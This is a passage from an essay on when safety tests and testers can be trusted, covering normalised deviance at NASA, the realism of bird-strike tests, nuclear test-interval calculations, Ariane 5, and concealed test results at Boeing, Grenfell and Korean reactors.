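La Porte objected that his Berkeley group had described how certain organisations worked and had never promised that good management could abolish accidents. This narrows the disagreement, but both sides still have trouble proving their case. Perrow's theory gives no rate at which accidents should occur, so its supporters can always say that an organisation with a good record has not had its accident yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and described what they had in common, but this cannot show that those features caused the good records, because organisations with bad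 records might share them.

The two sides can interpret the same event in opposite ways. After the false alarm of 1979, Brown found "considerable reassurance" in how people and machines had responded, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed on Brown's conclusion that the system had been "vindicated". Sagan saw the same alarm as a symptom of deeper faults in how the military had organised its warning system. Brown was right that the safeguards had worked that morning, but his prediction about the future was wrong. This matters for trust in testers because outsiders have to rely on their predictions about the next test.

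### How bad results become acceptable

In the NORAD cases, everyone agreed afterwards that something had gone wrong. By contrast, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who had looked at worrying results for years and come to see them as normal. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

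The rocket's engineers had expected pressure to tighten the joint, but a test in 1977 showed that pressure opened it. Later, shuttles came back with O-rings that hot gas had eroded, damage the design did not allow for. The engineers ran more tests and calculated how much damage a ring could take. They concluded that a safe margin remained and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

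Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers followed NASA's rules, wrote down what they found and believed what they wrote. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The rig crew on Deepwater Horizon explained away a bad test result in one evening, whereas NASA and its contractor took years, with careful analysis at each step.

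Downer thinks Vaughan's evidence also supports a more forgiving interpretation. A complex machine departs from its designers' predictions in many small ways, nearly all of them harmless, so engineers could not have known in advance which departure was the "deviant" one. This argument is persuasive for the early flights but less so for the final decision to launch, because the evening before, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing, and their managers overruled them.

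On either interpretation, a critic guided by the honesty claim would have searched NASA's reports for lies and found sincere engineers who recorded the damage. The critic would have learned more by asking what result would make the engineers stop flying, and whether they had relaxed that standard since the first tests.

### How far does a test resemble real use?

A test can mislead even when its standard is fixed and the tester is honest. In a 1993 article, the sociologist Trevor Pinch pointed out that every test involves projecting from how a machine behaves in the test to how it will behave in use. The projection holds only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter, and somebody has to judge whether they are.

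Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, found engineers arguing over this about nuclear missiles. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war with the Soviet Union they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics questioned whether accuracy on the Pacific route proved accuracy over the Arctic. The missiles' defenders answered that they understood the differences well enough to correct for them.

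Downer explains that a potentially infinite number of things might affect a test's result, and a tester can control only some of them. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of relevance. Testers use their theories about the machine to choose which things to reproduce, but the test is supposed to check those same theories. Safety tests are harder still because they try to copy the world "in every way except those that create actual hazards".

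Downer's main example is the test of whether a jet engine can survive sucking in birds. He described it in the article "When the Chick Hits the Fan" (2007) and again in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009). Engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at the speed it would reach in a maximum climb, and use compressed air to fire a dead four-pound bird, often a chicken, into it. For very large engines, the bird weighs eight pounds. The engineers also fire a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and another of sixteen three-ounce birds.

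The engine fails the test if it breaks up, catches fire, throws pieces of blade through its casing or cannot be shut down. With the smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its power or stops within five minutes.

Even with those criteria, people have to interpret the result. If two birds hit the same blade and wreck the engine, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees the tests, may decide that this was unrepresentative and pass the engine. It may also fail an engine that survives because the birds missed its most vulnerable point.

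Critics have also asked how closely the test resembles a real collision:

- **The species.** The FAA specifies the birds' weight but not the species. Chickens are cheap, but aircraft seldom hit them. After a cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson explained that cormorants are "chunkier" and have more bones than some other birds. Engineers have found that small differences in a bird's volume or density can matter.
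- **The flock.** Sixteen small birds stand for a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The test includes no volley of large birds, although geese, swans and storks fly in flocks.
- **The speed.** The cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, roughly an aircraft's speed at take-off and landing, but aircraft below 10,000 feet may fly at 250 knots. The FAA believes that the lower speed puts more stress on the critical part of the blade. The Airline Pilots Association calls this an unproven assumption.

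In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese after taking off from New York and came down in the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The bird test for engines had never included a flock of large birds, so the accident did not show that anyone had cheated or botched the test. Downer doubts that any efficient engine could survive such a flock, and he considers it reasonable to accept a rare forced landing to keep flights affordable.

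Such a gap is most dangerous when nobody knows about it. In 1988, a Boeing 737 belonging to Aloha Airlines suffered a massive fuselage failure in flight over Hawaii. According to Downer, the designers had misunderstood how aluminium weakens under a particular combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet pattern and salty air. They had never tried that combination, and the safety tests did not include it, so the tests could not reveal the mistake. Downer calls such events epistemic accidents because they result from a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, they can have a single cause, and engineers can prevent a repetition once they understand the false belief.

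This excuses testers only if they could not have known better, which is often disputed. Downer offers the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a partial example, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when it was built. He concedes that the case is weaker if the operator should have kept up with later science. Chernobyl is a weaker example still, because the reactor's designers had test results showing what the rods could do.

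If judging a test takes so much expertise, outsiders will struggle to do it. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), Downer argues that the FAA cannot fully assess a new aircraft itself, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own engineers and regulates by deciding whom to trust. On that view, more test results cannot replace trust in the testers, because the results depend on the testers' judgement.

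Long use can help correct errors that tests miss. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that undetectable errors can survive even the most rigorous assessment, and treats the extraordinary reliability of airliners as an achievement that needs explaining. In the first version of his bird essay, he warned against thinking that we know a complex machine before we have used it for a long time, but in the magazine version published that summer, he wrote that even long use was not enough to know one. Aviation's record supports the first version, but it took millions of flights and many fatal accidents to build, and few other dangerous technologies can be improved that way.

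### Realistic tests can be more dangerous

Testers often have to choose between learning more and risking less. The most informative test of a nuclear missile would be to fire an armed one along its wartime route, but that could start a war. NORAD learned most about its warning software by running it on the live system, where a simulated attack could reach the people who would respond to a real one. The separate test centre removed that danger, but its staff had to judge whether a copy of the system behaved like the original. OpenAI had a similar choice in July 2026. Agents that could not install any software would have been easier to contain, but testing them would have revealed less about what the models could do.

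A test can be made more realistic without becoming more dangerous. A freshly killed bird is a better substitute for a live one than a badly thawed bird, and it is no more hazardous to the engineers. If the FAA is right about blade stress, a more realistic speed would make the test easier to pass. Testers can also protect themselves with distance and barriers, as SpaceX did when it kept its staff well away from the Crew Dragon test stand.

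Sometimes testers can increase realism in stages. Downer describes a bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol, leaving a sludge that farmers could use as fertiliser. The first tests for the US Environmental Protection Agency used sterile soil, which contained none of the organisms the bacterium would meet on a farm. A field trial would have been far more realistic, but if the bacterium had proved harmful, it might have been impossible to recover. Elaine Ingham, one of the scientists who studied it, later warned that it could have spread around the world. She withdrew her claim that the agency had already approved field trials and accepted that her fears went beyond her evidence.

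Her research team in Oregon had tried something between the two. They added the sludge to samples of living soil with wheat growing in them, and the wheat was dead within two weeks.

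## Do safety tests raise or lower the risk overall?

A list of accidents during tests cannot show whether testing raises or lowers the overall risk, because it leaves out the accidents that tests prevented. Reliability engineers, who study how equipment fails, compare the two by asking how often to test a device when every test does some harm. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely worked on this problem for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (1981), five years before Chernobyl.

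### The best interval between tests

Some devices, such as backup generators, sit idle until an emergency. If one breaks while idle, nobody notices until someone tests it or needs it. Suppose such a device breaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, staff test it every *T* hours and repair any fault they find, and each test puts it out of service for τ hours.

Engineers call the share of time when the device would not work its unavailability. The chance that it breaks between two tests is about λ*T*. On average it breaks halfway through the interval, so it is broken without anyone knowing for about λ*T*/2 of the time. Testing takes it out of service for a further τ/*T*. The average unavailability is therefore about

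λ*T*/2 + τ/*T*

which is lowest when *T* = √(2τ/λ).

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, the device breaks about once every 11 years. If each test takes it out of service for two hours, the best interval between tests is about 632 hours, or 26 days, and the device is unavailable 0.6 percent of the time. With yearly tests it is unavailable 4.4 percent of the time, nearly all of it because of faults that nobody has noticed. Daily tests would raise this to more than 8 percent, because the device would be out of service for two hours every day. Small errors in the interval matter little, since doubling it from 632 hours raises the unavailability only to 0.8 percent.

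So far the only harm from a test is lost time. Now let *p* be the chance that a test itself starts an accident, and *f* the hourly rate of emergencies in which the plant needs the device. Accidents per hour are then

*f*(λ*T*/2 + τ/*T*) + *p*/*T*

and the best interval becomes √(2(τ + *p*/*f*)/λ). In effect, the danger of the test counts as *p*/*f* extra hours out of service.

Suppose emergencies occur at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, or about one every 14 months. If one test in 10,000 starts an accident, the best interval between tests rises slightly, to about 775 hours. If one in 100 does, the interval rises to about 4,500 hours, or six months.

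The table compares these schedules with no testing. Without tests, staff would discover a broken device only in an emergency, and the device would be broken in about one emergency in eleven.

| Schedule | Tests that start an accident | Accidents per century |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | None | 8 |
| Every 775 hours | 1 in 100 | 12 |
| Every 4,500 hours | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| Every 775 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 |

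The same test can therefore raise the overall risk at one frequency and lower it at another. Running the more dangerous test every month would cause more accidents than it prevented, but running it twice a year would halve the number of accidents. Making the test safer reduces accidents much more than running it less often does.

Eliminating the test would lower the overall risk only if more than about 8 percent of tests started an accident. That threshold is much lower when emergencies are very rare. If the plant needed the device once in 10,000 years, a test that started an accident once in 500 runs would do more harm than good, no matter how rarely staff ran it. Lifeboat drills are perhaps the closest real example, since crews so rarely abandon ship.

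### What the formula leaves out

The calculation requires measured rates. Engineers can estimate λ for a common type of generator from thousands of past starts, but the makers of a new technology have no such record. They may also be badly wrong about *p*. The planners of the Chernobyl test thought of it as electrical work and would presumably have put the chance of destroying the reactor near zero. With that estimate, the formula would have supported going ahead.

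It also counts every accident as equally bad. This is easy to correct if somebody can judge how much the accidents differ in severity, because one that is a tenth as severe can count as a tenth of an accident. The Crew Dragon explosion, which hurt nobody, would count for much less than an explosion in flight. But an accident during a test can also be worse than one in normal use, if the testers have switched off protection that would normally limit the damage.

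Some faults go undetected however often staff repeat a test. NRC staff raised this problem about the emergency shutdown systems of American reactors, where the main worry is a common-mode failure, a single fault that disables several supposedly independent parts. They reasoned that if tests cannot detect a tenth of such faults, testing much more often will hardly make the system more reliable, and that extensive testing could even introduce such faults. In a separate evaluation, the NRC warned that estimates for very reliable systems are highly uncertain because these systems fail too rarely to provide much data.

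### Tests that wore out the generators

American nuclear plants have emergency diesel generators, as Chernobyl did. Plants used to test them with "fast cold starts". NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983) describes how operators started the engine without first warming or lubricating it, then rapidly sped it up and loaded it. The test was realistic because the engine would have to do roughly the same in an emergency, but many in the industry worried about what it did to the engines.

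The regulator, the NRC, soon agreed. In Generic Letter 84-15, *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), it told plants that these tests caused "premature diesel engine degradation" and gave them 90 days to explain how they avoided such starts or would reduce them. The letter was part of an effort to make the generators more reliable, because their failure was one of the main contributors to the risk of core damage in a blackout.

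One utility, MP&L, replied that operators should lubricate the engine before every planned start, except for one cold fast start at least every 18 months. This kept the realistic test but made it rare. The NRC later revised its guidance to eliminate cold fast starts and reduce "accelerated" testing, the more frequent tests that followed repeated failures. Under the old rules, the engines in the worst condition could get the most wear from testing. Generators across the industry were already about 98 percent reliable when the NRC staff described this revision, so that figure is not evidence that gentler testing worked.

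### Forty tests a day

The diesel tests were a small part of the testing programme. In *Staff Actions to Reduce Testing at Power* (1988), Stello, the NRC's most senior staff official, reported that the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania carried out 14,888 routine tests in 1986, or more than 40 a day. The plant's operating rules required about 98 percent of them.

NRC staff went through the standard rules line by line and visited five sites. They looked for tests that could disturb a running reactor, wear out equipment unnecessarily, or require more working time or radiation exposure than their safety value justified. Testing and inspection accounted for about a fifth of the radiation dose people received at a reactor.

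The tests did cause unplanned shutdowns, mostly when staff were checking the instruments that trigger a scram or start other safety systems. But Stello put the number at less than one per plant per year, a small fraction of all such shutdowns. The NRC was approving industry proposals to run these instrument tests a third as often. Another proposal under review was to test turbine valves every three months instead of every week, if the manufacturer agreed.

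Stello also thought that better maintenance could do more for safety than testing, which can only limit how long a device stays broken. Maintenance can keep it from breaking. Many of the failures that tests revealed came from dirt or from loose, bent or broken parts, which staff should have dealt with earlier.

NRC's *Issue 112*, about a proposal from the owners of Westinghouse reactors to test less, predicted that the change would reduce accidental shutdowns but make the scram system slightly less likely to work when needed. The owners also had financial reasons to want fewer tests, since they paid for the staff time and lost income whenever a test stopped a reactor.

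The NRC published its full review in 1992 as NUREG-1366 and kept most of the programme. The NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing During Power* (1993) reports that the staff found most of the testing on running reactors important, but also found that doing less of it would improve safety and that only a small fraction of the test intervals needed relaxing. This is a fairly strong endorsement of testing, because the staff had set out to find tests they could cut.

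Plants later gained more freedom to set their own test intervals. Under a method described in NRC documents, they estimate how each change affects the risk of core damage and reassess it periodically. By 2018, more than 80 percent of operating American reactors had adopted this approach, according to *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, an article by the industry's trade association, NEI.

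### Weighing one test at a time

In a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC, *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992) tried to measure the good and the harm done by individual tests. They listed four ways a test can add risk: it can disturb the plant enough to shut the reactor down, wear out the equipment, leave a device wrongly set, or keep it out of service during the test. They concentrated on shutdowns and wear.

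To count shutdowns, the researchers examined the 1985 records of 30 boiling-water reactors. They found 197 disturbances that caused or required a shutdown while a reactor was running at a quarter of its full power or more. Nine of these, just under 5 percent, came from two kinds of test. Six happened during tests of the devices that stop a turbine from spinning too fast, and three during tests of the main steam isolation valves, which close to keep radioactive steam from escaping. Two other kinds of test in the study caused none that year.

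Some of these shutdowns happened because the test revealed a real fault. At Dresden 3, in Illinois, a valve contaminated with grease stuck during a turbine test in January 1985, causing the reactor to shut down.

A shutdown also rarely leads to an accident. The researchers used a risk model built for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, in which fewer than one in a million disturbances of the kind the valve tests caused would lead to core damage. With this model, they calculated the yearly chance of core damage from the faults a test could detect and from the test itself. They called a test "risk-effective" if the first was greater than the second.

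The steam valve test passed at its usual interval of three months. It added about one chance in 5.5 million of core damage per year, while the faults it was meant to catch added almost three times as much. The two risks would be equal if staff ran the test every 54 days. If each test is equally likely to cause a shutdown, the sum of the two risks is also lowest at that interval, as in the formula above.

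At least one plant tested much more often than every 54 days. Operators at Quad Cities 2, also in Illinois, were testing the valves every two weeks when a test shut down the reactor. By the study's figures, the combined risk is about twice as high at that interval as at 54 days. The danger claim was therefore right about a real safety test, and the remedy was to test less often.

The data behind this are thin. Kim and colleagues had only three shutdowns from valve tests, and they assumed that all 30 plants tested quarterly although they knew that some did not. Their estimate that 6.7 percent of the tests would cause a shutdown relied on the Peach Bottom model's figure for how often such disturbances occur. Three shutdowns in 120 quarterly tests would be only 2.5 percent. That would shorten the break-even interval to about 33 days, but a two-week interval is too short on either estimate.

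They also wrote that extending the interval between valve tests from 91 to 150 days would increase the combined risk only marginally, but their own figures show a rise of 38 percent. They warned against more than roughly doubling an interval, because people who seldom perform a test may make more mistakes. The formula does not account for this, since it treats the danger of each test as fixed.

Wear is harder to weigh because it builds up. In the study's model of a diesel generator, every start makes the engine slightly more likely to fail later. Monthly tests did more good than harm for 61 tests, or about five years after an overhaul, and quarterly tests for 111 tests, or about 28 years. By the end of those 28 years, however, the total risk was about three times as high as after five years of monthly testing, partly because a broken generator went unnoticed for longer. Overhauling the engine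 or starting it more gently partly avoids the trade-off between wear and undetected faults. The researchers took their wear rates from earlier studies and cautioned that the rates vary greatly between generators.

Similar work went on outside the United States. An IAEA survey of such methods included a rearranged test schedule for the diesel generators at Forsmark, in Sweden.

### An accident that a test would have prevented

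The interval formula applies to devices that break. A design fault is present from the start, and a test finds it only by recreating the conditions that expose it. Skipping or delaying such a test can be more dangerous than running it. Unit 4 at Chernobyl, for instance, entered service without the rundown test.

Flight 501, the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, is a clearer case. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence and broke up. Furniss reported in the magazine Flight International that it was carrying four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million.

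*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traced the loss of the rocket to the units that measured its position and movement. Engineers had reused these units from the older Ariane 4, with almost the same software. The part of the software that aligned the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had once been useful on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5.

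The new rocket built up horizontal speed five times as fast as the old one. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed grew too large for the alignment software to handle, and the backup unit shut itself down. The main unit ran identical software and did the same a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

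Engineers had tested the units rigorously against heat, vibration and other physical conditions, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. A ground test could have simulated that path using a turntable and simulated acceleration signals. According to Lions, such a test would have exposed the fault.

The engineers had a second chance in their simulations of the whole flight. They originally planned to include the real units, but in 1992 decided to use software substitutes. The inquiry accepted that their reasons were technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had proved the equipment. Furniss quotes the manager of the satellite project as saying that management had refused to approve a system test.

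The claim that the missing test would have prevented this accident is unusually well supported. After the flight, investigators ran the units' software on a computer with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way. The test would also have put nobody at risk. Without it, the maiden flight became the first trial of the units under Ariane 5's conditions. The inquiry recommended complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible. In a second report, Furniss put the total cost of the corrective measures at up to $320 million.

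### What nobody has counted

No published dataset appears to compare the harm that safety tests cause with the harm they prevent across several industries. One would be difficult to build because researchers would have to model what would have happened without the tests to estimate how many accidents they prevented. Industries also record different outcomes. The British lifeboat figures are for deaths, while the American reactor figures are for shutdowns, nearly all of which hurt nobody.

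The best evidence comes from nuclear power, because American plants had to report their shutdowns and already had detailed models of how accidents could develop. This evidence supports testing in general, but it also supports the complaint that some tests were too frequent or too harsh. The evidence is still incomplete. In 1985, the turbine tests caused twice as many shutdowns as the steam valve tests. Kim and colleagues could estimate the risk added by the turbine tests' shutdowns but not the benefit of the tests, because the Peach Bottom model did not include the turbine's control valves.

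## When is an accident during a test a reason to distrust the tester?

Kim and colleagues could judge the steam valve tests because they knew roughly how many each plant had run. Outsiders who hear about an accident at a company or laboratory seldom know how many tests came before it, so one accident is poor evidence for the competence claim.

### Accidents per test

Suppose a careful tester runs 1,000 tests, each with a 0.1 percent chance of an accident, while a careless tester runs 50 tests, each with a 1 percent chance. If *p* is the chance of an accident in each test and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* tests safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

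1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is 63 percent for the careful tester and 40 percent for the careless one. If an outsider learns that one of these testers has had an accident, but not which, and had no earlier reason to suspect either, the odds are about 1.6 to 1 that it was the careful one.

The careless tester is ten times as likely to cause an accident in each test, but the careful tester runs twenty times as many tests, so on average the careful tester causes one accident and the careless tester causes half of one. People living next to the test site might therefore prefer the careless tester. Their worry would be about the amount of testing rather than anyone's skill, so it falls under the danger claim.

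The odds change as the outsider learns more:

| What the outsider knows | Chance if the tester is careful | Chance if the tester is careless | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one accident, number of tests unknown | 37% | 31% | 1.2 to 1 for careful |
| Exactly two accidents, number of tests unknown | 18% | 8% | 2.4 to 1 for careful |
| One accident in 50 tests | 5% | 31% | 6 to 1 for careless |
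| Two accidents in 50 tests | 0.1% | 8% | 65 to 1 for careless |
| One accident in 1,000 tests | 37% | 0.04% | Over 800 to 1 for careful |

In the first two rows, the outsider knows only that the careful tester runs 1,000 tests and the careless one runs 50. A second accident then makes it more likely that the tester is the careful one, because testers who run more tests have more accidents. Once the outsider knows that the tester ran only 50 tests, a single accident is strong evidence that the tester is careless.

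Real testing programmes can be much larger than this. If each of the nearly 15,000 tests at Limerick in 1986 had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a mishap, the plant would have had a 77 percent chance of at least one that year.

### What the tester did before the accident

Outsiders often cannot find out how many tests someone has run, but they may learn from an investigation how the tester behaved. Suppose that 60 percent of careless testers' accidents follow an alarm that they ignored, and only 10 percent of careful testers' accidents do. Learning that a single accident followed an ignored alarm would then move the odds from 1.2 to 1 in favour of the tester being careful to 5 to 1 in favour of the tester being careless. On Deepwater Horizon, the supervisors explained away a pressure reading, which is much better evidence against them than the explosion alone would be.

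Hindsight can distort this reasoning. After an accident, investigators search for warnings that people missed, but nobody does this after an uneventful test. If half of careful testers' accidents also followed an ignored alarm, the odds in the example would be even. If Dyatlov was right that RBMK operators used to dismiss real power surges as false alarms, the habit does little to distinguish one crew from another.

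Improvised changes matter because a tester's good record covers only the tests they actually ran. When the pilots of Flight 888T and the staff at Chernobyl departed from their plans, they were running new tests that nobody had reviewed, so earlier successes were a poor guide. Changing a plan can still be sensible, but a competent tester has a procedure for deciding on changes and doesn't rely on what seems reasonable at the time.

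When the same kind of failure recurs after the tester has promised to fix it, it damages trust in the tester. The two test-data errors in the American missile warning system in March 1980 were far less frightening than the 1979 alarm, but they are stronger evidence that the military had not learned to control its tests well, because they came after Brown's assurance to the president.

### When accident counts reward silence

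All these judgements depend on the tester admitting that something went wrong. On 9 February 2012, staff at Kori 1, a South Korean reactor that was down for refuelling, made a mistake while testing the main generator, and the plant lost power. One emergency diesel generator failed to start and the other was under maintenance. The two connections to outside power were also unavailable, one because workers had not set it up properly after maintenance. The blackout lasted almost 12 minutes, and for 11 of them the plant had no cooling.

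The plant manager told the regulator about the blackout on 12 March, more than a month after it happened. This account comes from Philip Andrews-Speed of the National University of Singapore, whom the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor quotes at length in *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020). The manager explained that the plant could have lost public confidence and its credibility with the operating company's management if the blackout had been reported.

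The blackout is fairly serious evidence about the plant's competence, because several backups had been allowed to become unavailable at the same time. The manager's silence is evidence about honesty. During that month, anyone ranking reactors by reported accidents would have rated Kori 1 above a plant that had promptly admitted a smaller accident.

The worst cases of dishonesty may involve no accident during a test. The Soviet institutions that kept quiet about the flaw in the RBMK's control rods had learned of it from start-up tests that harmed nobody. Three more recent scandals, in aviation, construction and nuclear power, also involved no accident during a test.

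### A result that never reached the regulator

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On each aircraft, a vane that measured the angle of attack gave false readings, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on one vane at a time, although the aircraft had two, and most pilots did not know that the program existed.

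Boeing's own testing had revealed the danger. In a flight simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". US guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, the aviation regulator, knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The test hurt nobody and correctly identified the danger, so a critic who looked for accidents in Boeing's test programme would have seen nothing wrong with it.

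Boeing pays these employees, whom the FAA calls authorized representatives. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2013, one representative had agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Others asked in 2015 and 2016 about a faulty vane and repeated activation, the problems that later brought down both aircraft. The committee found that Boeing did not properly address these concerns and that the representative who raised them in 2016 did not pass them to the FAA.

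In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Boeing was under financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money, and considered cutting thousands more from flight test support and simulator work. These pressures gave many people small reasons not to raise a problem that would cause delay, even if nobody wanted an unsafe aircraft.

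How dishonest this was is debatable. In their report for the committee, Democratic staff describe a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, but they accept that no rule required the company to disclose the simulator result and that some of the other omissions also broke no rules. But in a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors charged no one else. The admission shows that the regulator received false information about MCAS, though it is hard to say who else at Boeing was responsible.

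### Tests set up to be passed

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry led by Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the makers of the cladding and insulation added to the building in a refurbishment, according to BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*.

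Experts told the inquiry that the cladding was by far the largest contributor to the fire. Its panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into shallow boxes, called cassettes, and hang them on rails. By 2005 the manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that cassettes were much more dangerous in a fire than riveted panels. The inquiry found that the company concealed this from the market until after the disaster and let a British certification body issue a misleading certificate.

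Most of the insulation came from Celotex, which wanted to sell it for buildings more than 18 metres tall. The product could qualify if a full-size test wall containing it survived a fire, but the first wall failed in February 2014. In May, the company added fire-resistant boards to a second wall, which passed. The official test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that the testing laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), had been complicit.

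Another manufacturer, Kingspan, supplied a small part of the insulation. For years it promoted its product by citing one successful test from 2005, even though it changed the material's composition in 2006 and later tests of walls containing the product had disastrous results.

The companies gained access to a profitable market, and the people checking them depended on their fees. BRE was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. The inquiry found that BRE sometimes put commercial interests ahead of rigour, and that the certification body faced a similar conflict between keeping customers and scrutinising them. Hiring an outside laboratory therefore did little to make the results independent, because the manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory and helped decide what went into the test.

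The British government had no panels to sell, but it also kept a bad test result confidential. In 2001 a large fire test done for the government showed that panels with the same kind of plastic core burned violently, and the government did not tighten the rules.

Arconic has denied hiding information from customers or certifiers. Kingspan has acknowledged serious past failings but points out that the inquiry did not find that they caused the fire. The evidence against Celotex is particularly clear because anyone can compare the wall the laboratory burned with the wall described in its report.

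### A failure rewritten as a pass

South Korean officials announced in November 2012 that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates, covering 7,682 nuclear reactor parts that were not critical to safety. The following April, a tip-off led investigators to safety-critical control cables, which would carry signals between the control room and systems such as cooling in an accident. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reports that four reactors had these cables.

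According to Andrews-Speed, the manufacturer, JS Cable, won the contract although it could not make cable of the required quality. A Korean testing firm, Saehan TEP, could not carry out the necessary test, which simulates a severe loss of cooling water, so it sent samples to a laboratory in Canada. Only one of the first six passed. Two of the next six passed, but without the radiation exposure that the test required beforehand, so only one of the twelve samples had a valid pass.

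The reactors' operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), then told its engineering contractor to make the results acceptable. The contractor, the testing firm and the manufacturer agreed to alter the reports so that every sample passed. When the scandal broke, the regulator's chairman blamed an employee of the testing firm for changing the result. The first official explanation left out much more powerful people, as it had after Chernobyl.

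The Canadian laboratory was independent and had found the fault, but its work protected nobody because the results went back to companies that wanted a pass rather than to the regulator.

The forgery also hid a real defect. Power Magazine reported that cables at two reactors still under construction, Shin Kori 3 and 4, failed when KHNP had them re-evaluated. KHNP expected replacing 920 kilometres of cable to cost more than $2.8 billion and delay the reactors by at least six months.

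KHNP had decided in 2004 to buy such cable from a Korean company for the first time. Andrews-Speed points out that KHNP built, owned and operated the reactors, so it had to judge parts when rejecting them would delay its own projects. The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013) described close ties between the power companies, their suppliers and the firms that tested the parts, and reported that the prime minister had likened the industry to a mafia.

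The authorities indicted 100 people over the wider scandal, including a former chief executive of KHNP. An adviser to JS Cable went to prison for ten years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*. KHNP also sued the companies involved and was awarded 13.5 billion won, which would be odd if its own staff had asked for the false reports.

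These scandals cannot show how common such deception is, because only the cases that are discovered become public. South Korea is unusual in having searched the rest of its records. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reports 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more. About one document in a hundred was forged, so an inspector who picked 50 at random would have had a 60 percent chance of finding no forgeries.

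### Checks that do not depend on good character

Boeing's deception became public after two crashes, and the manufacturers' deception after a fire. Someone disclosed the Korean forgeries before anyone died. Established industries have tried to build institutions that reveal bad news earlier, or at least have someone without a stake examine it.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. Congress separated it completely from the transport department in 1975 because investigators may have to criticise the department's own regulators. International rules define the purpose of an air accident investigation as preventing further accidents, not assigning blame, which gives people more reason to cooperate. Some researchers want a similar body for AI accidents.

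Investigators can check what people tell them about an accident. After the Indonesian crash, a mechanic supplied photographs that supposedly documented work on the faulty vane, but investigators found that the photographs showed a different aircraft.

But bodies like the NTSB can only recommend changes, and they rely on manufacturers for technical knowledge. Some are also less independent than others. The Ethiopian government owns the airline whose 737 MAX crashed, and its transport ministry investigated the crash. American and French investigators complained publicly that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

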